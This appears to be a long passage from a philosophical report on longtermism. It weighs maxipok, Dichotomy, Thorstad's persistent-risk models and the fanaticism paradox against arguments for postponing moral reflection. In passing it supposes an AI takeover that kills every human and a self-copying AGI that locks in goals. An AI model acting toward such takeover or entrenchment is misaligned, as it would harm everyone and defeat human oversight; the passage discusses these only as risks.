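Bostrom replied that anyone can make a principle safer by weakening it, until all that remains is "do what is best" and the philosopher can rest in "perfect sterility". This complaint is fair, because telling people to improve the trajectory gives them little idea where to begin. His more substantial point was that many sufficiently good civilisations might "asymptote to the optimal track", getting ever closer to the best course. Extinction would then be the main thing to avoid.

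MacAskill and Assadi turn this thought into a claim they call Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, nearly all the probability lies in two clusters of futures, one with almost no value and one with very high value, and no action can move outcomes outside both clusters. If differences within each cluster are also small compared with the gap between them, the only important thing anyone can do is make the high-value cluster more likely.

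### Three defences of Dichotomy

Bostrom suggested the convergence defence. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might inevitably go on to achieve 90%, just as a planet's gravity captures any object that comes close enough. MacAskill and Assadi answer with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Less concentrated societies could also fail, by never finding the right values or by being unable to undo earlier decisions.

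A more careful version of the convergence argument comes from economics. People may get less satisfaction from each additional unit they spend on themselves, but the same satisfaction from every unit they spend on moral causes. Suppose someone who has spent 100 units on themselves would always rather give the rest to moral causes. They would give half of 200 units, but 99.99% of a million. Since people in the future may be extremely rich, even those with only a weak wish to do good could end up spending most of the universe's resources on moral causes.

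MacAskill and Assadi reply that selfish wants don't always run out. Someone might want to collect galaxies, and if many people each want to be the richest person alive, their demands have no limit. Moral wants can also be mistaken, so a rich civilisation might build endless temples to a god who doesn't exist. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also consider a weaker possibility, in which only some people find the right values but get most of what they want by trading with the rest. This seems easier to achieve than universal agreement, but it still requires such people to exist and have something to trade.

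Even if the convergence defence worked, it would permit only a limited postponement. Civilisations are supposed to converge because their members reflect, work out what is good and act on it. A civilisation that always postponed reflection would be an exception to this trend, so the defence would not show that its postponement was harmless.

A different defence is that value has a fairly low upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, living in freedom and peace on an Earth with its nature restored. Most people would not give up a guarantee of that future for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If their intuition is right, a decent surviving future may already have much of the value that any future could have. Postponing reflection would then do little harm, because reflection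 could add little value.

This works only if the limit falls within a narrow range. If it is too high, most surviving futures fall well short of it. If it is too low, the world is already close to it, and preserving a vast future isn't especially important. A limit on total value also makes the importance of present actions depend on how well ancient societies and alien civilisations have fared, which seems irrelevant. If the universe already contains a great deal of life, humanity can change the total only slightly, and for small changes a limited scale behaves almost like an unlimited one.

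MacAskill and Assadi's other objection is that badness doesn't seem to have a comparable limit. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach, so if a common-sense utopia is close to the best possible outcome, the worst would be more than 10²² times as far from zero as the best. Even a one in 10²² chance of that outcome would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, which would not support maxipok. But this objection gives decisive weight to a minute probability, and philosophers adopt limits on value partly to avoid such reasoning, so the narrow range is the more convincing objection.

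The remaining defence is that the best use of resources is far better than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi call the best use "valorium", whatever it turns out to be. In their precise version of the claim, other uses that produce something good have on average less than a thousandth of the value of the near-best ones. A civilisation that produced valorium would have a future so enormously good that a future spent producing anything else would be worth almost nothing by comparison.

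The evidence on this is limited and mixed, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the light or sound that causes them, and pleasure may behave similarly. People also seem unwilling to swap ten years as good as their best moments for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible.

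They argue that the defence fails even if valorium exists, because different groups may divide the universe between them. If groups that produce valorium control 30% of the resources, the future has about 30% of the best possible value, and 31% would be better. A reader of the forum version correctly objected that a division among very many groups would make total value more predictable. If a thousand groups each had an independent 30% chance of choosing valorium, the total would nearly always be between 26% and 34%. But raising each group's chance to 31% would raise that whole range by about one point, and Dichotomy rules out any action that does so. If S starts at 80%, that one-point change would be worth as much as raising the chance of survival by about 2.7 points.

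This defence also creates a problem for anyone who wants to postpone reflection. If almost all value depends on finding and choosing valorium, a civilisation that never works out what valorium is will probably achieve almost no value. Failing to reflect would be one of the largest existential risks, and maxipok would recommend reflection. So Dichotomy favours postponement only if it rests on convergence or on a low limit to value.

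Uncertainty counts against all three defences. Someone who gives Dichotomy a 50% chance, and otherwise expects futures to vary smoothly in value, should expect many outcomes in between. Dichotomy could still dominate the calculation if far more were at stake when it is true. But MacAskill and Assadi point out that the same reasoning would give even more weight to a theory on which valorium is a hundred times better still, then to a more extreme theory, and so on without end. It is safer not to base the decision on the most extreme theory.

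### What maxipok has to claim

To test maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi restate it as the factual claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best in its existential impact. For example, an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact would need to have at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

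In his forum comments, collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects that this is much stronger than the principle he once accepted, and probably stronger than anything Bostrom believed. It leads MacAskill and Assadi to attack an equally strong version of Dichotomy, which he finds implausible from the start. He also argues that showing that better actions exist isn't enough to make people drop a rule of thumb. They need a practical way to find those actions and some reason to think that looking for them would do more good than following the rule.

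He finds a weaker version of Dichotomy much more plausible. On this version, most lock-ins that have predictable long-term effects and lead away from the best outcomes leave a future less than 10% as good as it would have been without them, and so would count as existential catastrophes. He stresses the word "most" and grants that a universe split evenly between good and bad civilisations would be an exception. The world government, with its 5% loss, would be another.

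This criticism seems fair as a defence of the rule of thumb. One counterexample shows that maxipok can mislead people, but not how often. MacAskill and Assadi do offer a replacement, working on "grand challenges", or events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. But applying that test requires estimating the quantities that are hardest to estimate. Maxipok is also easier for rivals to agree on, since hostile governments may all want to avoid extinction while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

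None of this helps the deferral argument, because a rule of thumb can't justify postponing moral reflection at every date. If most bad lock-ins are existential catastrophes, as Cotton-Barratt suspects, his version of maxipok also supports early reflection wherever it would make those lock-ins less likely.

### Whether anything except catastrophe lasts

The other way to defend postponing moral reflection is to deny that improvements last. *Beyond Maxipok*, an essay on good reflective governance, presents this denial as the basis of maxipok. On this view, the effects of everything short of a catastrophe eventually fade, even those of wars and dictatorships, so the results of reflecting early would fade too.

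MacAskill and Assadi call this persistence scepticism, and point out that it supports a narrower goal than maxipok. If dictatorships always end, a dictatorship can't be an existential catastrophe, and the only goal left is the survival of the civilisation that humans began. That goal gives no reason to prevent a takeover by AI systems, even one that killed every human, because the AI systems would continue the civilisation. Yet Ord ranks AI as the greatest existential risk, so someone who relies on persistence scepticism to put safety first would have to give up much of what safety usually includes.

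The view also requires very high confidence. Suppose a reform makes the world 5% better, and half of the remaining benefit disappears every thousand years. Its total benefit is worth about 72 years of the future. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the benefit is permanent. In a billion-year future, that chance is worth 500,000 years, or about 7,000 times as much. A persistence sceptic therefore has to rule out even fairly small chances of permanence, not just show that most reforms fade.

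MacAskill and Assadi think that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and one of the two ways they describe it happening is through artificial general intelligence. Human rulers die and their successors change course, but a digital system could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places, and compare itself with the originals to check its goals had not drifted. A government that had such a system enforce a constitution might keep it in force indefinitely. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the forum version of the argument, doubted that fixed goals would be enough, since a system that keeps learning may come to understand its goals differently.

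The other mechanism is the settlement of space. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, because they are far apart and defenders could surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy whatever an attacker hoped to gain. Whoever arrived first might then keep their territory, and their values with it, for as long as the stars last. This could fix a mixture of good and bad values in place without anyone conquering the world.

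Lesser events could have permanent effects by leading to one of these. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who can at first hold power for only ten years. The dictator uses that time to secure another twenty, and artificial general intelligence arrives before those years end. Someone who judged the original coup by the usual lifespan of dictatorships would have badly underestimated how long its effects could last.

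Beckstead's examples are more mundane. When a reader asked what could last without being a catastrophe, Beckstead suggested a constitution that only a large supermajority can amend. If its rules unfairly favour one class of people and the supermajority never forms, the whole future is a fraction worse than it could have been. It is harder to believe that the rules would survive for millions of years unless something like the enforcement system above protected them.

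How strongly this counts against postponing reflection depends on whether reflection can happen before lock-in. In *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes* (March 2025), Cotton-Barratt described the situation as "sort of a race" to get a good process steering the future before a bad one is. People can also slow this race by delaying irreversible decisions. MacAskill and Assadi suggest, for example, a temporary ban on claiming or settling territory in space. In the example of the extra decade of safety work, a moratorium that cut the chance of lock-in from 1% to 0.1% would make waiting slightly better than starting at once. But somebody would first have to decide which choices were serious enough to forbid, and that already takes some reflection on what the future is for.

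## Thorstad's models: how persistent risk shrinks the value at stake

The deferral argument assumes that humanity may have a vast future if it survives. Many people who accept this also think existential risk is high, and they treat the danger as a further reason to reduce it. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad (2023) argues that the belief in high risk undermines the belief in a vast future. If risk is high in every century, humanity probably won't last long whatever anyone does now, so there is less future to save.

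### The simple model

Thorstad begins with a model that Ord devised. An early account of it, based on Ord's unpublished draft, is given by Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*. Each century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same chance, r, of an existential catastrophe, after which nothing of value happens. Humanity gets a century's value only if it survives that century, so the expected value of the future is

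v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one. At 1% it is worth 99v, and at 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Now suppose people could remove all of this century's risk but none of the risk in later centuries. They would be sure of this century, worth v, and would then face the same prospects as before, worth 4v. The total would rise from 4v to 5v, a gain of only v. If the risk were 1% per century, the total would rise from 99v to 100v, again a gain of v. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains f × v at any level of risk.

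Lower risk leaves more future to save but less danger to remove, and the two effects cancel exactly. In the draft that Sittler quotes, Ord wrote that there is "no sweet spot between these extremes". But a reduction of a given number of percentage points is worth less if pessimists are right that the risk is high. Removing a tenth of a point gains 0.5v when the risk is 0.2% but only 0.005v when it is 20%.

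Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth a decade of human civilisation, which is a great deal. But very small cuts no longer have the importance that Bostrom gave them. Cutting the risk by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century, or about a hundredth of one life if ten billion people are alive. Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

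### Centuries that grow in value

Later centuries might be worth more than this one because more people are alive or their lives are better. Under linear growth the nth century is worth n times v, under quadratic growth n² times v, and under cubic growth n³ times v. Cubic growth roughly fits a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction at a fixed speed. The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10% cut in this century's risk.

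| Risk per century | No growth | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v | 60.5v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v | 73,505v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v | 75 million v |

Growth makes safety work more valuable, but it also makes that value fall faster as the estimated risk rises. Under quadratic growth, the same proportional cut in risk is about 11,000 times less valuable if the estimated risk is 20% rather than 0.2%.

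Value could also rise much faster and then level off. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the 2022 forum version of Thorstad's paper, argued that civilisation might soon be worth at least a billion times as much per century as it is now, based on the energy available from the sun. Muñoz Morán (2023), in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, modelled growth of this general kind. Even with constant risk, a small reduction in that risk lasting one year was worth about 360,000 times as much as without growth.

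So the stakes can be enormous without a long future. This helps the case for safety work more than the case for postponing reflection, because waiting uses up a small share of the future only if the future is long. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity would last about four more centuries on average, however rich it became, and a century of waiting would use up much of that time.

### Why the stakes depend on a time of perils

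Cutting risk in every future century at once doesn't help the pessimist much either. If the cut is a fraction f, Thorstad shows that it gains

f/(1 − f) × v/r.

Starting from a risk of 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth about 0.56v and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45v.

The stakes become much larger if the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. This is the time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose that the perils last N centuries, including this one, and that a safe future is worth V afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then gains at most f × v during the perils, plus

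f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × V.

Here f × r is the extra chance of surviving this century, and (1 − r)^(N − 1) is the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries. The table shows the gain from a 10% cut in this century's risk if the risk is 20% per century until the perils end.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
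| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Surviving the present perils has great value only if they are short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces that chance every day for a year. The first person should put great effort into surviving, because they have a 64% chance of reaching a long life. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

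### Reasons to expect that risk will fall

Pessimists usually say that risk is high because technology has become so powerful. Thorstad replies that future technology will be even more powerful, so pessimists need to explain why the risk would fall. He examines three possible explanations.

Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague to support the enormous fall in risk that pessimists need. For example, a more united humanity would give more weight to risks that now fall mostly on other countries. But several countries already have at least 5% of the world's people, so unity could make safety at most twenty times as important to them. Even if risk also fell twentyfold, from 20% to 1% per century, the future would be worth only 99v.

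Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but by Ord's estimates natural risks are a tiny part of the total risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could survive a hostile superintelligence or a pathogen designed to kill everyone. Settlements around distant stars would be safer, but they are probably millennia away.

The explanation Thorstad takes most seriously is economic. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Risk might therefore rise and then fall, as some economists think pollution does. Leopold Aschenbrenner built a model of this in 2020. Thorstad objected that it treated consumption as the source of the risk, whereas pessimists blame technology, and that it assumed societies would spend the right amount on safety. Countries have an incentive to leave that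 spending to others.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) answer the first objection with a new model in which technology itself creates the danger. The annual chance of catastrophe is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy, giving up the rest for safety. β is larger than α, so restraint reduces risk more strongly than technology raises it, and a rich enough society can become safer without becoming poorer. For example, suppose that α = 1 and β = 2, and that technology quadruples while people cut x from 1 to 0.4. Risk falls to 4 × 0.4² = 0.64 of its old level, while consumption rises to 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 times its old level.

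The planner in this model may discount the future at any rate, so safety doesn't depend on caring about people a million years from now. But because the model assumes a planner, it shows only that a well-governed society would have good reason to leave the time of perils, not that rival governments will do so.

A risk may also fall too slowly for humanity to survive indefinitely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that indefinite survival is possible only if the risks over all time have a finite sum. The sum is finite in Ord's example, where the risk shrinks by a tenth each century, but not in the simple model, where the risk never changes. It is also infinite if the risk is 1% this century, 1/2% in the next, 1/3% in the one after and so on, so a catastrophe would eventually be certain. With those risks, humanity would still have about an 85% chance of surviving a billion years, so the condition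 matters less if the usable future is finite.

### The route through artificial intelligence

Advanced AI might end the time of perils by managing the other risks, but Thorstad sets this explanation aside in a footnote because he thinks it raises too many questions for a single paper. The most detailed short defence of the idea comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, in the comments on *The discount rate is not zero*, a 2022 forum post. Shulman expects cheap detection and sterilisation to stop engineered diseases, and AI systems whose goals match human ones to block those whose goals don't. He also expects jointly inspected AI systems to enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He puts the chance of reaching a stable state of this kind above 50%, and the risk afterwards at about one in a million per century.

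If he is right, the stakes are vast. With two centuries of perils and that later risk, the 10% cut in the table would gain about 16,000v. This future still differs somewhat from the one Bostrom's calculation used. As Sittler observes, a risk of one in a million per century makes surviving for a billion years almost impossible. The chance is about one in 22,000, and the average future lasts about 100 million years.

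*Charting the precipice* (2023), by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is more sceptical. It breaks the AI route, and the claim that this route makes reducing risk overwhelmingly valuable, into 18 premises, including that aligned AI is capable enough to solve the other risks and that the solutions last. Rethink Priorities thinks it is reasonable to have a low credence in all the premises together, perhaps below 1%. If they were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all 18 were true would be only about 2%. But they are not independent, some concern ethics rather than the level of risk, and Rethink Priorities calls them placeholders and allows that some may be unnecessary. The list is therefore less convincing as evidence for a figure near 1% than as a reason to ask for more defence of Shulman's 50%.

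Readers of the 2022 forum post also disagreed about where the burden of proof lies. One argued that humanity's long survival shows that risk used to be low. If it is high now, it must either stay high or fall again, and staying high isn't obviously the more natural assumption. Another replied that a rising trend, a slow oscillation or a rare sudden change would all make persistent high risk more likely than a brief peak. It seems that history alone can't settle this, because the danger depends on technologies that nobody has used before.

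Another reply is that survival is evidence of safety. Suppose people think it equally likely that the permanent risk per century is 20% or 0.1%. Their estimate for this century is about 10%. If humanity survives ten centuries, the 20% figure becomes much less likely, and the estimate falls to about 2% even though the actual risk has not changed.

This kind of uncertainty makes a long future more likely, but it doesn't raise the value of removing this century's risk. In the same example, removing that risk gains v whether the risk is permanently high or permanently low, so the expected gain is also v. Multiplying the average risk, about 10%, by the average value of the future after this century, about 500v, gives about 50v, which is wrong because the high risk and the long future occur in different cases. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, also argues for giving weight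 to low estimates of constant risk. Doing so raises the value of reducing this century's risk by one percentage point, but not the value of reducing it by a given fraction.

A time of perils seems quite possible, and the AI route gives it more support than the three explanations Thorstad criticises do. How much a small credence in it should count is a separate problem. These replies don't refute his conditional conclusion that anyone who thinks risk is high and the future is very long has to expect risk to fall soon, fall far and stay low.

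### What this means for postponing reflection

Thorstad doesn't discuss reflection, so the inferences from here on are this report's own. The first premise of the deferral argument requires a long future, and so requires risk to fall and stay low. This is inconsistent with the claim that humanity will never achieve security. Someone who says that reflection must wait because the dangers will never end therefore can't also argue that the wait is short compared with a future of a billion years.

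Suppose that the risk stays at r forever, that a century of safety work reduces only that century's risk, and that starting to reflect would double the value of this century and every later one. Waiting a century is then worthwhile only if the work removes at least (1 − r)/(2 − r) of the century's risk. That is 44% when r is 20% and almost half when r is 1%, whereas removing one part in ten million was enough in Bostrom's billion-year future.

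If safety work could always pass this test, the best policy would be to wait forever. With a risk of 1% per century, and safety work that removed 60% of it, a civilisation that never reflected would have a future worth 249v, against 198v for one that reflected at once and gave up the safety work. But the value at stake would be only a few hundred centuries' worth, and the argument for waiting would fail if some people could reflect while others kept the risk down.

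Humanity could have a vast future without ever recognising or declaring that it is secure. Survival alone provides evidence of security only slowly. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't yet happened in n trials, gives 1/(n + 2). If each century is a trial, the estimated risk is still about 1% per century after 10,000 safe years, and it would take 100 million years to fall to one in a million. A civilisation could therefore be secure for most of its history while each generation, looking only at the record, saw good reason to do more safety work. To recognise their security sooner, people would have to understand what causes the risk and agree beforehand on what evidence would show that they had dealt with it.

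### When every cut in risk is permanent

The assumption most favourable to deferral is that safety work lowers the risk in every later century. If the risk starts at 1% per century, halving it raises the value of the future from 99v to 199v, and halving it again raises the value to 399v. Each halving roughly doubles the value of the future, so the reason for another halving never seems to weaken.

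Muñoz Morán doubts that real cuts in risk often last more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and somebody else would probably have taken a similar step later. If that is right, most safety work has to be renewed and the doublings don't accumulate.

Even if every cut in risk is permanent, the doublings stop when the risk no longer determines how long the future lasts. A billion-year future contains ten million centuries, so this happens once r is well below one in ten million.

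| Risk per century | Expected length of the future | Gain from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 centuries | 101% |
| One in a million | 1 million centuries | 99% |
| One in 10 million | 6.3 million centuries | 24% |
| One in 100 million | 9.5 million centuries | 2.5% |
| One in a billion | 9.95 million centuries | 0.25% |

It takes about 17 halvings to get from 1% to one in ten million. At one halving per century, that is 1,700 years.

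Reflection that doubled F, the value of the future if humanity survives, would be worth as much as any one of those halvings. People who can do both still have to choose which to do first. Suppose each takes a century, the risk starts at 1%, and reflection doubles the value of every century after it ends. Halving the risk first gives a future worth about 394v and reflecting first gives about 393v, so safety should come first, though the advantage is only a quarter of 1%.

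This advantage is so small that people should reflect first if waiting a century carries more than about a one in 200 chance that lock-in will permanently prevent the doubling. The advantage also shrinks as humanity becomes safer. Once the risk has fallen to one in 10,000 per century, people should reflect first if the chance of lock-in is above about one in 20,000.

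## Beckstead and Thomas's deals: very small probabilities of very large gains

As humanity becomes safer, the case for waiting rests on ever smaller cuts in risk, which seem worthwhile only because the future is so large. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) use a story about a dying person and a persistent devil to show how such reasoning can go badly wrong.

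### Fifty thousand trades

God has given a dying person a ticket that is good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. The person accepts, and the devil then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each later ticket is worth ten times as many years as the one before and is 0.1% less likely to work.

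| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 50% |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | about 1% |
| 20,713 | 10²⁰⁷¹³ | about one in a billion |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than one in 10²¹ |

Each swap multiplies the expected number of happy years by 10 × 0.999 = 9.99, so someone who maximises that number accepts every swap. The person makes 50,000 swaps and, predictably, dies the same night.

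In Beckstead and Thomas's deals, a series of apparently good decisions trades a certain benefit for almost no chance of getting anything. This happens even though every prize is finite and the swaps come to an end, whereas the trouble in the puzzle about Ms C came from an infinite reward and the lack of a last day.

### Recklessness, timidity and intransitivity

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or intransitive. On a reckless theory, any sure thing is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough finite prize. On a timid theory, at least one trade like the devil's is not worth taking, because for some payoff no finite increase in size makes up for a slight drop in probability, however strictly someone defines "slight". An intransitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.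 These are the only options because someone who accepts every small swap, and whose preferences are transitive, must prefer the last ticket to the first, which is reckless.

People who maximise expected value are reckless if value has no upper limit and timid if it has one. Total utilitarianism sets no limit on the value of creating good lives, so the standard utilitarians Bostrom addressed in 2003 are reckless.

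Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinity. A reckless person prefers a tiny chance of enough happy years to any sure thing, so must also prefer the same tiny chance of infinitely many. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are very confident, but not certain, that infinite value is impossible. They can build a utopia or search for a way to achieve infinite value. If they are obsessed with infinity, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search, grow ever more certain that it will fail, and never stop. This is a clear case of endless postponement that involves no danger.

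Timidity has problems of its own. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and on a timid theory a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large, would be no better. Someone then changes the prize so that it usually saves 10,000 lives, but one time in a hundred saves only 999. That is plainly an improvement. Each further improvement multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After a thousand improvements, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody, which on the timid theory is no better than the original raffle. If value has a limit, it may also be wrong to accept one extra second of misery on tails to get 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads instead of 10¹⁰.

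Beckstead and Thomas say less about intransitivity, though they think their paradox is a fair reason to take it more seriously. Someone who accepts every swap but prefers the first ticket to the last would pay to trade the last for the first, and could then repeat the whole series. Someone with an intransitive view of postponement might hold that each extra century of waiting is an improvement but that ten thousand extra centuries are not. Many people would probably agree with both claims, but the claims together don't settle when to stop waiting.

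### Where expected value and maxipok disagree

Beckstead and Thomas do not discuss maxipok, but their definitions can be used to classify it. Suppose that starting to reflect now would make a surviving future ten times as valuable, but would lower humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 89.91%. This is the devil's trade, a tenfold prize for a 0.1% smaller chance of getting it. Anyone who maximises unbounded expected value would accept it, but a follower of maxipok would refuse it, even if reflection made the future 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ times better, because it makes an OK outcome slightly less likely.

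Maxipok's refusal of these trades easily meets the definition of timidity. A theory is timid if, whatever the standard of closeness, it rejects such trades for even one payoff and one pair of close probabilities. Maxipok rejects them for every OK payoff and every drop in probability.

However, the definition applies to complete theories of which prospects are better, and Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb. Maxipok can also agree with unbounded expected value in practice, because if Dichotomy is true, nobody can offer the devil's trade.

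The deferral argument relies on unbounded expected value to show that tiny cuts in risk are enormously important. If reflection could greatly improve the future, then using maxipok to postpone it is inconsistent with that reasoning, because it means refusing trades that unbounded expected value recommends. The argument's third premise, that reflecting sooner gains only a little, would remove the inconsistency, but the argument would then depend almost entirely on that premise.

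Unbounded expected value isn't a safe guide for advocates of reflection either. A civilisation that accepted 693 trades like the one above would halve its chance of survival, and unbounded expected value would give it no reason to stop there. Ord's risk budget would prevent this by limiting the total danger, but it would involve some timidity.

Accepting an upper limit on value can lengthen the best wait, even though it makes the future less astronomically important. Suppose that every 100 million years of good civilisation closes half the remaining gap to the limit. A billion-year future then gets within about a thousandth of the limit, and losing its final year matters very little. A year's delay loses about one part in 150 billion of the future's value, compared with one part in a billion when every year counts equally. In the earlier example where the remaining risk halves every century,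 the best wait rises from 1,900 years to 2,700. In the example where risk falls more slowly, it rises from 100,000 years to about 1.2 million.

### Arguments for and against fanaticism

Most philosophers now call recklessness "fanaticism". In *Summary*, a short account of a paper defending fanaticism, Harris gives the example of a donor who can spend £1,500 on mosquito nets, which will probably save a life, or on a project to simulate brains so that valuable life can continue indefinitely. The project is very unlikely to succeed, because its goal is probably physically impossible. A fanatic supports it if success would be valuable enough.

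Wilkinson (2020) argues in *In defense of fanaticism* that avoiding this conclusion is worse than accepting it. People who avoid it must turn down attractive trades, and their rankings of gambles may depend on remote events that they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas give a similar argument about distant galaxies. They show that a timid theory can deny that it is better to create a trillion times as many happy lives with a trillion times the probability, which seems obvious. This can happen if other happy people might exist in a distant galaxy and the chance that they do is linked to the gamble in the right way.

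In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021) replies that distant events must sometimes matter anyway. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Gamble W creates two happy lives if this happens on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. Gambles X and Y have the same probabilities but create one fewer life in each case, so W is better than either. If distant events never mattered, having W both here and in another galaxy would be better than having X here and Y there.

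But an extra coin can link the gambles. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap results. Each gamble still has the right probabilities, but together they always create as many lives as two copies of W. Since the two pairs always have the same result, neither can be better than the other. The principle may still hold for gambles with finitely many outcomes, but Russell thinks its general failure should make people less confident in it.

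Wilkinson's favourite argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know little. Someone who rejects fanaticism may have to prefer a risky option to a safe one because they are uncertain how well people lived there. Yet they may also know that they would lose this preference after years of research, whatever the findings. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

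But fanatics have the same problem. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) describe Lin, who values money without limit and owns a ticket for a coin game whose prize doubles with every toss before the first head. The ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum. Somebody offers her a ticket for a separate but identical game, plus $100, so she spends $50 on travel to make the swap. On arrival she learns that the other ticket has won $16, and she goes home without swapping, having spent the $50 for nothing. She would have refused the swap whatever the other ticket had won, since any actual prize is finite.

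Russell finds neither argument for fanaticism persuasive, but says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true. The answer matters less for postponement than it might seem, because the loss from delay also grows with the size of the future. If the future were large enough, a fanatic would give up any fixed present good for a one-in-a-billion cut in existential risk, but should worry just as much about a one-in-a-billion chance that waiting would ruin the whole future.

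### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore very small probabilities, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. The simplest version fails because every outcome is improbable if described in enough detail. Beckstead and Thomas improve it by ignoring only the very best and worst outcomes, up to some threshold of probability, except to break ties. This still has the strange result that a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives, if it falls just below the threshold, is no better than a chance of creating one life that falls just above it.

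This rule applies to the probability of the catastrophe, not to the change in that probability. Suppose the threshold is one in a million. If the remaining risk is 5%, the catastrophe is far too likely to ignore, so even a one-in-a-billion cut in risk counts. Once the remaining risk is below one in a million, almost any gain from starting to reflect outweighs more safety work. In the example where risk halves every century, this shortens the best wait from 1,900 years to 1,700. In the slower example the rule changes nothing, because the best wait ends when the remaining risk is still one in ten thousand.

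Under a stricter rule, people would ignore the small chance that their own effort makes the difference. They would disregard a one-in-a-billion cut in risk even if a million such cuts would together reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, notes that it is hard to find a view that undermines the usual longtermist projects but not the case for voting or wearing a seatbelt. He also thinks that, with the matter so unsettled, it would be naive to prioritize preventing extinction at odds as low as one in a quadrillion.

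### Estimating a change of one in a billion

Even people who would act on a one-in-a-billion cut in risk need some way to tell that they are making one. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney estimates how much $1 million could raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years. He assumes that if everyone worked on nothing else throughout that period, the chance would rise by at least one percentage point. Since $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, it would raise the chance by at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney considers this far too pessimistic, and another estimate he cites implies an increase of one in ten million, five million times as large.

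Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on reducing existential risk, and each million dollars reduces it by the same amount. A year's spending then cuts the risk by between one in 50 billion and one in 10,000. That range includes the one-in-a-billion cut needed to justify a year's delay. The pessimistic figure is probably wrong, but the width of the range shows how little anyone could say about a much safer world, where the remaining dangers would be more obscure.

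The effect could also be harmful. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, find it unclear whether faster economic growth raises or lowers existential risk. Growth might shorten a dangerous period, but it might also bring powerful AI before the governments and companies that build it have developed better values. Suppose that a year of late safety work will either lower the risk by one in a million or raise it by the same amount. The expected reduction in risk reaches one in a billion only if the work is at least 50.05% likely to help, and nobody can tell a 50.05% chance from a 50% chance in a case like this.

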